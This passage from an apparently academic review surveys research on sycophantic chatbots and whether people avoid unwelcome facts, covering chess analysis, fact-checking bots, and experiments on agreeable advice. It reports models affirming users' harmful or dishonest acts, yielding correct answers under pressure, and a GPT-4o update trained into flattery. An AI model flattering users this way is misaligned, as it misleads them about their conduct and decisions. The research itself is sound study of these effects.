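An adviser can help the shop owner face the accounts only if the owner asks about them in a way that allows for bad news. Researchers have rarely observed people choosing whether to ask such questions. The closest evidence comes from online chess, where players can ask a computer to show them their mistakes in any finished game. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, found that players did so after 21 percent of the games they won or drew, but only 11 percent of the games they lost.

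### Lost games

The players used Lichess, a free website that offers analysis by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Stockfish rates every move and shows what the player should have done instead. Lichess shows whether someone requested an analysis but not who, so Riedl and Bogert looked only at games against bots, where any request probably came from the human player. They collected 403,010 games by 52,251 people. The comparison of wins and losses uses 8,304 players who requested analysis of some games but not others.

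Turning down free information counts as avoiding an unwelcome fact only if the person expects bad news and refuses it for that reason. These chess players all used the free analysis at some point, and a loser can expect to see more mistakes than a winner can. It is less clear whether players turn it down to avoid bad news, because some may enjoy replaying a win.

Stronger players were more likely to analyse their losses. The odds rose by about 23 percent for each 300 or so rating points (one standard deviation), while the odds of analysing a win hardly changed. Riedl and Bogert suggest that people who are good at something and identify with it find criticism easier to take. But their estimates imply that even very strong players analysed losses less often than wins.

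Riedl and Bogert doubt that aversion to bad news is the main reason players skip the analysis more often after losses. A player who is tired or half-interested one evening will tend to lose more and also to skip the analysis, so the two would go together even if losing discouraged nobody from looking. They had no direct measure of motivation, so they predicted each game's result from four things they thought would reflect motivation: the strength of the opponent, the number of recent losses, how quickly the player was starting new games, and whether the player was new to playing bots. They then added the error in each prediction to their main model.

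Before the correction, the estimated effect of losing was −1.62, meaning that players requested less analysis after losses than after wins. Afterwards it was +0.14, which would mean slightly more requests after losses. Riedl and Bogert conclude from the corrected estimate, which accounts for motivation, that players do see the value of learning from failure. The change of sign is fragile, though, because a version of the model that lets the effect of losing vary with skill gives a corrected figure of −0.06, and the margins of error around both corrected figures allow a sizeable effect in either direction.

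The original gap remains. In the corrected model, it comes from the part of each result that the prediction missed, which has an estimate of −1.78. If a player had the same chance of losing each of two games, and lost one and won the other, the total difference between the games is 0.14 − 1.78, or −1.64, almost the same as before. So players seem to skip the analysis mainly after losses that were hard to predict. Tiredness could explain this, but so could hurt pride, since losing to a weak opponent is more embarrassing than losing to a strong one.

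It is also unclear how much players lost by not analysing their games. Analysing losses was associated with slightly better play later on, and analysing wins with slightly worse play, but neither association remained after correcting for motivation. Players may have learned nothing from the analysis, in which case skipping it did not harm them.

A chess engine can't tell a player that the opponent was lucky, so a player who wanted to avoid bad news could only choose not to ask. With a chatbot, the shop owner can also ask and steer the answer. The chess result counts against the view that people avoid facts mainly because they feel ashamed in front of others. These players could study their mistakes without showing them to a coach, and most of the time they still didn't.

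### Choosing an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it briefly with each of three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent of people chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the third expected by chance.

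Compared with people who chose the challenging chatbot, those who chose the agreeable one found their chatbot easier to talk to and were more likely to say that it had understood them best. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and they were less likely to call its advice objective. At least some people seem to have noticed a difference between the chatbot they liked and the one most likely to correct them.

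This shows a preference for talking to an agreeable chatbot, which is weaker than a refusal to hear unwelcome facts. Participants had already heard the challenging chatbot's objections when they made their choice. The researchers asked which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, and someone might enjoy talking to one chatbot but consult another about whether they had been in the wrong. The neutral chatbot may also have seemed cold, because the researchers removed validating language from its replies. Even so, 45 percent of participants chose one of the two chatbots that were not designed to agree with them.

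Two of the other studies suggest that agreeable chatbots appeal to people partly because they provide what people usually want from friends. In one, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support from either a chatbot or someone close to them. They valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from a person, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the other, 391 people discussed a situation with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. They rated the agreeable one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not detectably higher for information.

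An agreeable chatbot may also make people less inclined to consult their friends. In a further study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, then talked to a chatbot. Those given the agreeable one felt more strongly than the others that they had discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26), and expected that making their friend or relative understand would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18). A shop owner who feels this way may never talk to the friend who would have asked about the rent.

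In the largest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, so that automatic agreement might do harm.

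People in every group still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was weaker among users of the agreeable chatbot than among users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). Users of the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent no less time with other people. They seem to have been less satisfied because they compared these interactions with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

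Users of the agreeable chatbot did not differ detectably from users of the neutral one in intellectual humility, meaning the willingness to accept that one might be wrong (d = 0.01). They were also no more certain of their views. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more, or make them worse at seeing that party's side.

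The three-week study also provides some evidence that people don't avoid hearing unwelcome things. About 16 percent of people with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 conversations, but those with the challenging chatbot were not detectably more likely to drop out than those with other chatbots. A bonus for finishing gave people a reason to stay, but those who could hardly bear to hear objections to their plans would probably have quit anyway.

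### Whom people turn to next

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whether using a chatbot changes whom people want to confide in. In a study conducted with OpenAI, they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal subjects, non-personal subjects or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants chose whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both a chatbot and a human.

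| Subject of the daily conversations | Chose a chatbot, day 1 | Chose a chatbot, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. But preferences barely changed among people who discussed non-personal subjects, which suggests that confiding in the chatbot, not just getting used to it, caused the change. People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were also more likely to choose a chatbot at the end. This is only a correlation, and people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have confided in it more and so received more sympathy.

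These preferences are self-reported, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants turned to afterwards. The final sample included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed too many daily conversations. People who disliked talking to a chatbot may have been among the first to stop.

Shi and colleagues also ran three shorter studies in which people chose whether to share a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger. Between 63 and 76 percent chose the chatbot. People who chose the chatbot expected it to be much less judgemental than a stranger, while people who chose the stranger expected no difference. In two of the studies, the researchers then ignored these choices and randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to a chatbot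 said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

People in those conversations wrote about 29 words per message to the chatbot and 21 to the stranger. This fits the evidence that people will tell a machine things they would hide from a person. But the chatbot and the stranger were both instructed to be supportive, so choosing either one did not mean turning down an unwelcome fact. Participants who chose the chatbot seem to have been avoiding judgement. Talking to a chatbot could be a first step towards looking at the accounts for a shop owner who would otherwise have told nobody. But an owner who used to discuss the shop with a blunt friend, and now uses a chatbot instead, may hear less of the truth.

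### When users' approval shapes the product

People also influence what chatbots tell them by rating them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four assistants that ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one, which they called objective, to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told the second to be mildly flattering and the third to be strongly flattering, and gave the fourth no special instructions.

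On a general knowledge test, all four assistants got between 53 and 55 percent of the questions right. They differed much more when a simulated user kept pressing them to accept a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to talk with one of the assistants about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The table shows how often each assistant ended with the right answer under pressure, and how much higher people rated the other three, on five-point scales, than the objective one.

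| Assistant | Correct under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective assistant less than the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. But adding flattery did not raise ratings above the ordinary model's, perhaps because that model was already agreeable. On three sets of opinion questions, its answers matched the user's view between 72 and 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would have been neutral.

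Nobody in this study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Participants did not choose their assistant, the accuracy figures come from a separate test, and the policy questions had no agreed answer. The objective assistant also differed from the others in tone, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. Disagreement itself may still have had some effect, because people became less confident of their opinion in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary one. This finding is statistically less secure than the ratings.

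In a second study, Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, get feedback from an assistant, and revise them. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly flattering one, but their finished emails were no better. A company that looked only at these results and the objective assistant's lower ratings would have little reason to choose it.

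An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how training on user feedback can make a chatbot more flattering. The company later said that training on users' clicks had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It had given too much weight to short-term approval, and its pre-release checks didn't test specifically for sycophancy. Training a model on millions of thumbs-up clicks for pleasant answers can make frank answers rarer for everyone, including people who would have wanted them, even though the users who clicked weren't refusing to hear anything. User ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude raise a similar concern.

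Many users, however, complained about the update's flattery or mocked it, and their complaints helped get the update withdrawn. By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, many people who had grown attached to the older model objected, and some said it felt like losing a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. Users protested again when the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

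Many of the protesters missed GPT-4o's warmth or its familiar personality, and a model can be warm without agreeing with everything. They were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. The episode shows that users' approval and attachment can change what a company offers, but it is much weaker evidence that users wanted to hear falsehoods.

### Choosing whom to ask about the news

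People have a clearer opportunity to avoid unwelcome facts in political news, because they can choose both which claims to check and who checks them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 Americans a choice between two fact-checking chatbots. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart, and participants saw these examples before choosing. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

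This choice did little to shield people from unwelcome facts, even though it looks like avoidance. Both chatbots labelled most headlines correctly, including ones that their users would have liked to be true. After a correct verdict, people's trust in true headlines rose by an average of 1.09 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in false ones fell by 0.85. Participants may also have chosen as they did because they thought the outlets they knew were more accurate. Trust in a false headline fell less when the headline suited the person's politics, which is a sign of motivated reasoning after the choice.

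In a companion experiment, 412 people had to use both chatbots. Even the chatbot from the other side of politics moved their trust in headlines in the right direction when its verdict was correct, although it was somewhat less effective at persuading them of true headlines that favoured their opponents. As in the experiments on conspiracy theories, people accepted corrections they might not have sought. They also followed the chatbots' mistakes, and a wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct one raised it.

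On X, formerly Twitter, people can ask a chatbot whether a post is true by tagging the chatbot in a public reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined more than 1.5 million of these requests, made in English between February and September 2025 to Grok, the chatbot built into X, and its rival Perplexity. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In a related survey experiment, people's party affected how they responded to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those from Perplexity.

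Users of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. For Democrats, this fits the idea that people question what they don't want to believe. It fits less well for Republicans, who were more often questioning their own side. But Republicans may see more posts from fellow Republicans, and those who ask about such posts may be hoping for public confirmation.

Many requests lead to an answer that the asker may not have expected. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok judged true or false, it judged 51.4 percent true. If people had asked only about posts they doubted, about half of these verdicts would have contradicted their doubts. But the researchers could not tell which answer each person wanted.

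Some requests are not meant as questions. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify the requests, and it labelled 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. A spot check found users who had tagged Grok to mock the person who wrote the post. *‘Grok, is this true?’* (2026), a study of 525 replies to Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election, found that most mentions of Grok were negative in tone and only 1 percent were positive. But embarrassing an opponent before an audience can't be the whole explanation, because Grok's answers often reach few people. Wack and Warren cite this finding from Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), who analysed 169,137 posts that called on Grok.

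None of these studies of X can show avoidance, because they include only the claims that somebody decided to check. A person who checks every damaging story about their own party, but never one about the other party, would appear in the data as a frequent fact-checker. To detect this bias, researchers would need to know which posts each user had seen, then compare how often the user checked welcome and unwelcome posts that were equally doubtful. The chess study comes closer to being able to show avoidance, because Riedl and Bogert could see which games players chose not to analyse.

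## Does agreeable or personalised advice change what people believe and do?

People who want reassurance from a chatbot can usually get it, but it does harm only if it changes what they believe or do. Two large studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results. In one, people who got agreeable advice about a quarrel were surer that they had been right, and less willing to make amends, than people who got disapproving advice. In the other, an agreeable chatbot moved people away from the choice they had been leaning towards.

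### Who was in the wrong

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used about 3,000 requests for personal advice, about 6,600 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these disputes and affirmed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest acts.

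Cheng and colleagues' best-known figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, is easy to misread. On the requests for advice, humans affirmed what the person had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time. The labels on the paper's charts suggest that the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, or about 87 percent. But this rate counts only replies that took a clear position, and a typical model took one on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests. In an earlier version of the paper, they also counted the unclear replies in several ways, and nearly all the models still affirmed users more than humans did.

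The models seldom told people outright that they were right. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship", which a reader could easily take for analysis. The Decoder reports another example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o commended the person's intention to clean up.

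In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) objected that the highly rated online comments used as a human comparison may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and put people off using it. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human comparison is perfect. They had used judges with no stake in the dispute because people often see a chatbot as a neutral outsider, and the result held when they used paid online raters instead. They left open whether a user's friends would have been more or less agreeable than these judges. So a chatbot may flatter the shop owner more than a stranger would, but perhaps no more than a spouse who also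 wants the shop to survive.

Three experiments then tested how such advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. The table shows, on seven-point scales, how people who got agreeable advice differed from those who got disapproving advice.

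| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they had much more information about these than the chatbot did. Judging from the published margins of error, those differences were about 0.6 standard deviations for belief and 0.25 for willingness to repair the relationship. In messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants who got disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got agreeable advice.

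A friendly tone made no detectable difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but agreement affected them about equally whoever they thought the writer was. Agreement affected them more if they thought the adviser was objective, and they described the agreeable and disapproving chatbots as objective about equally often. They also rated agreeable replies as better and trusted the agreeable adviser more. One possible reason for the agreeable chatbot's influence is that fewer than one in ten of its messages in the live conversations discussed how the other person might have seen things.

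However, no group in these experiments made its judgements without advice, so the results don't show how much each chatbot changed people's belief that they were right. The published percentages imply that this belief averaged about 5.2 out of 7 after the agreeable conversation and 4.2 after the disapproving one. The agreeable chatbot could have caused all of this difference or none of it. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

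Ordinary chatbots probably behave more like the agreeable version. Given the same conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed people's actions at rates much closer to the agreeable chatbot's than to the disapproving one's. The experiments therefore show how differently a user might judge a quarrel if the chatbot were disapproving, but not that an ordinary chatbot makes people more stubborn than they would have been alone.

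If the disapproving chatbot caused much of the difference, the experiments are also evidence that people can accept an unwelcome verdict about themselves. But in the live conversations the chatbot told everyone they were in the wrong, even though the researchers had sought conflicts in which either side might have a case. Some participants may have accepted blame they didn't deserve. The forum's judgement gives some reason to think that people in the imagined disputes should have apologised, but nobody had judged the real disputes.

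### Political opinions and self-regard

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. They conclude that because people like flattering chatbots and fail to notice the flattery, these chatbots could create "echo chambers" that make people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident.

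That conclusion depends on which chatbots people used. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments, but models explicitly told to flatter or disagree sometimes did have an effect. So the experiments show that a company could change people's opinions by making a chatbot more flattering, but give little evidence that ordinary chatbots were already doing so. A standard chatbot may have had so little effect because people have usually heard the main arguments about a polarised issue many times. They are less likely to have heard the arguments about their own business or marriage, so a chatbot's advice might influence them more on those subjects.

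PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that flattery also inflated people's views of themselves, and that people enjoyed the flattering chatbots because of the validation. This is more relevant to unwelcome facts than the political results are, since most people would rather not learn that they are ordinary. Still, thinking too well of oneself after a conversation is different from rejecting evidence of a particular failing.

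### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann included a group of people who made the same decisions without a chatbot. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks, chosen at random from 30. Some tasks had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on people's values or tastes, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Most tasks involved real money.

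Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a little or a lot. On about a third of the tasks, they then decided without help. On another third, they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to behave like ChatGPT before deciding. On the rest, they talked with a version instructed to help them feel confident about the way they were leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62 percent supported the person's leaning. It was also more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, on all 30 tasks. If people simply followed the balance of arguments, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

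To test this, the researchers compared the gap between the two groups with and without the chatbot:

Change in gap = (U₁ − D₁) − (U₀ − D₀)

Here U is the average choice of people who leaned towards the higher option, and D is the average for those who leaned towards the lower one. The subscript is 1 for people who had talked to the chatbot and 0 for those who had not. Without the chatbot, the gap between U and D was 1.03 standard deviations. With it, people who leaned high chose 0.11 lower and people who leaned low chose 0.10 higher, so the gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth.

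The estimated gap shrank on 25 of the 30 tasks, although the evidence was reasonably strong on only ten. It seemed to grow on one, which asked how much to pay for coffee. The researchers detected no difference between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with correct answers and those without. On tasks with correct answers, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the movement was towards the truth.

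Part of the overall effect may come from how it was measured. Three tasks offered only two options, where any added randomness tends to shrink the gap because people who have chosen the highest option can move only one way. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with people's stated certainty about the best option, the average narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations. But randomness alone would not explain the gain in accuracy.

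Most experts surveyed did not predict this result. The researchers described the study to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 85 percent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82 percent expected it to push people further apart, and only 10 percent predicted as much narrowing as the experiment found. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged pessimistic answers.

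When the chatbot was instructed to boost people's confidence, 77 percent of its arguments were supporting ones, and the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. So the extra flattery cancelled most or all of the narrowing, but on average it did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. The balance of arguments predicted the effect better than flattering language did. This fits Batista and Griffiths's finding that their chatbot seemed to mislead people more through its choice of examples than through praise.

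People did not want the extra flattery either. They rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. Naveed and Fain similarly found that adding flattery to an ordinary model did not raise its ratings. Cheng and colleagues tested a different choice, and their participants preferred agreement to disapproval. Together, these results suggest that many people like some agreement but not an unlimited amount.

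Before some of the decisions, participants could also say whether they would rather use a chatbot for this task or a later one. They were more likely to want help with complicated tasks and those with correct answers, and less likely to want it with moral ones. This is evidence against the idea that people mainly want a chatbot to approve of their conduct, but it is weak because a decision about sending a stranger part of $3 gives them little to feel guilty about.

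Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in their experiment. The researchers detected no trend towards more sycophancy after 2024.

### Correcting for flattery

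Conlon and Schwardmann explain these results with a model in which users correct for the bias they expect a chatbot to have towards their views. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the owners of two similar shops are deciding how many hours a week to employ an assistant. The first leans towards 10 hours and the second towards 30. The chatbot's estimate is 20 for both, but it shifts its answer four hours towards each owner's view, recommending 16 to the first and 24 to the second.

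Owners who expect this shift can work back to 20. If each then settles halfway between their own figure and the corrected estimate, they choose 15 and 25 hours, so the gap between them falls from 20 hours to 10. In general, the final gap is

10 + (*b* − *b̂*)

where *b* is how far the chatbot shifts its answer and *b̂* is how far the owners expect it to.

| Actual shift, in hours | Expected shift | Final choices | Gap |
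|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 and 25 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 15 and 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 13 and 27 | 14 |
| 12 | 4 | 11 and 29 | 18 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 and 31 | 22 |

Flattery has no effect, however strong, if the owners fully expect it. Unexpected flattery leaves a wider gap between them, and if the surprise is large enough, they end up further apart than they started. This could explain why the extra-flattering chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one.

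But people can also move closer together without correcting for flattery. In the third row, the owners don't suspect any flattery, yet the gap falls from 20 hours to 14 because the chatbot's biased answers still contain some information. Better evidence that people correct for flattery is that those who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less often. Regular users may have learned how much chatbots flatter, although they may also be better at getting useful information from them.

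The assumption that a chatbot's advice contains information also helps explain why this model is more optimistic than those of Batista and Griffiths and of Chandra and colleagues. In their models, a chatbot that always flatters can choose its evidence entirely to suit the user's view, so the user may be able to infer little or nothing from it. The case for optimism therefore depends largely on whether real chatbots still mention inconvenient facts while being agreeable, as they often did in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks.

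### Shared opinions, tailored explanations and warmth

A chatbot can also adapt to a user by agreeing with their opinions, explaining things in terms of their background, or sounding friendly. Recent experiments that test these features separately suggest that people's trust in a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it influences them.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 1,000 people in the United Kingdom to discuss one of five issues, such as animal research or higher taxes on the rich, with a chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the proposal. People who shared its opinion rated it as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, but people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them.

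This suggests that people will listen to criticism, but the experiment may exaggerate the difference. People who give a strong opinion on one questionnaire tend to give a slightly milder one on the next, even when nothing happens in between. After a conversation with a disagreeing chatbot, that drift would look like persuasion. The experiment couldn't measure the drift because it had no group that went without a conversation. Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's did not detectably change how far people's opinions moved, and introverts even rated an introverted chatbot lower than extroverts did.

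Tailored explanations can also backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a fictional decision about flood defences. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks and decided whether to approve it. They then questioned an AI assistant that argued against the experts. Every version used the same arguments, but some related them to the person's work or hobbies, some added praise and emojis, and some did both.

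The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring or warmth alone weakened this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, while an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the extra words may have diluted the arguments, but they tested neither explanation. Neither feature detectably changed people's trust.

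Which version people used had no detectable effect on their decisions either. With every version, between 54 and 60 percent of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Far fewer switched from rejecting it to approving it. This shows that the assistant influenced people, but not that they chose badly, since neither side had the correct answer. It also suggests that a chatbot doesn't need to know anything about people to change their minds, at least on a subject that is new to them.

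This tailoring is milder than what a chatbot with a memory could do. The assistant had information about people's hobbies but not their decisions, and it never altered its arguments to suit the person. A chatbot with a record of how much the shop owner wanted to expand could select reasons for expanding, which would be closer to the one-sided advice that Conlon and Schwardmann studied.

Warmth may matter more when people have to decide whether to check a fact. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm version of the chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral version but added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". Participants could look things up elsewhere,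 and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

In one experiment, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. But whether they checked the answers depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some checked every answer, while others never did. A warm tone may therefore be riskiest for people who rarely check, although the experiment was too small to establish this.

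Participants who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This seems to count against Magnus's view that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. However, the researchers had decided in advance what mistakes the first chatbot would make, so a second one could still give the right answer. In everyday use, two chatbots may be more likely to make the same mistake.

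In these experiments, warmth made an assistant less persuasive about a budget, made people more likely to accept factual errors, and had no detectable effect on how people judged a quarrel. These results give little reason to expect warmth to have the same effect everywhere. A company could also remove a chatbot's emojis and praise but leave its advice one-sided.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments changed different features of the advice and compared it with different alternatives.

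| Study | Compared with | Default or instructed chatbot | What the study measured | Subject of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving reply or chatbot | Instructed in the live conversations; selected or rewritten replies in the imagined disputes | Stated beliefs and intentions, and written messages | An imagined dispute or the person's own quarrel |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chatbots with different degrees of agreement | Both | Stated attitudes and self-ratings | Assigned political topics |
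| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | One designed to resemble ordinary products, and one told to flatter more | Choices, mostly for real money | Assigned tasks |
| Eder and colleagues | A chatbot arguing the other side | Instructed | Stated opinions and ratings | Assigned debates |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | The same arguments in a plain style | Instructed | Stated confidence and a hypothetical decision | A fictional city |
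| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | The same answers in a neutral style | Prepared answers | Answers, with a small payment for accuracy, and websites visited | Assigned questions |

Different comparison groups probably explain much of the apparent conflict between Cheng and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann. An ordinary chatbot may raise some objections that people would not have thought of alone, but far fewer than a determined critic would. It could therefore leave them more open to the other side than no advice would, but less open than a critic would.

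The topic of the conversation also matters. In the 30-task experiment, each conversation began with a prewritten message describing the task and which way the participant was leaning, so the chatbot had most of the relevant facts, including those that counted against the participant's view. Someone describing a quarrel usually gives only one side of it, and may leave out the worst thing they said. Even a chatbot that raised objections would then have fewer facts to base them on.

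People also had little reason to defend their leanings in the 30 tasks, since they had formed those leanings only minutes earlier. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have more effect on decisions tied to a person's identity. Learning that you misjudged somebody else's tax bill need not be unwelcome, and a preference for sending a stranger $1 is not a fact. Their experiment is strong evidence that ordinary agreeable advice doesn't always push people towards extremes, but it cannot show how people react to facts they don't want to hear.

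Cheng and colleagues came closer to that situation, because many people want to believe that they behaved well in their own quarrels. But they measured how willing people said they were to apologise and did not check whether they later did. This matters because in the flood experiment, differences in people's stated confidence did not lead to detectable differences in their decisions. A shop owner might likewise leave a frank conversation less sure that the shop was sound, but still renew the lease.

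The remaining experiments cover smaller parts of the problem. Eder and colleagues' results suggest that people can be influenced by an adviser they don't much like, so unwelcome advice might still influence people even if it makes the adviser unpopular. The experiments on warmth and factual questions show that a friendly manner can help a mistake go unnoticed, but they didn't test unwelcome facts. Participants had no reason to hope, for example, that Venezuela had more plant species than Colombia.

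These results make what the shop owner includes in the first message especially important. If the owner includes the bank statements, even an agreeable chatbot may mention the losses, and an owner who expects flattery can give that warning extra weight. If the owner mentions only the slow season and the roadworks, they can correct for the chatbot's flattery but cannot recover facts the chatbot never had.

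## Do people reason worse once the chatbot is taken away?

After two years of consulting a chatbot, a shop owner may make good decisions but no longer be able to read a set of accounts. A researcher can find this out only by taking the chatbot away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where records of AI use show how people apply the skills they have but not whether they are developing new ones.

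Whether people reason worse after losing a chatbot depends on what their performance is compared with. Suppose people answer 60 percent of bookkeeping questions correctly before they get a chatbot and 90 percent with it. If they drop to 50 percent when it is taken away, they have lost some skill. If they return to 60 percent, they haven't lost any, but similar people who spent the same time practising alone might have reached 75 percent, in which case the chatbot's users missed a chance to learn. Researchers need a test beforehand to detect lost skill and a no-AI control group to detect missed learning, but few studies have good versions of both.

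### Fractions and reading

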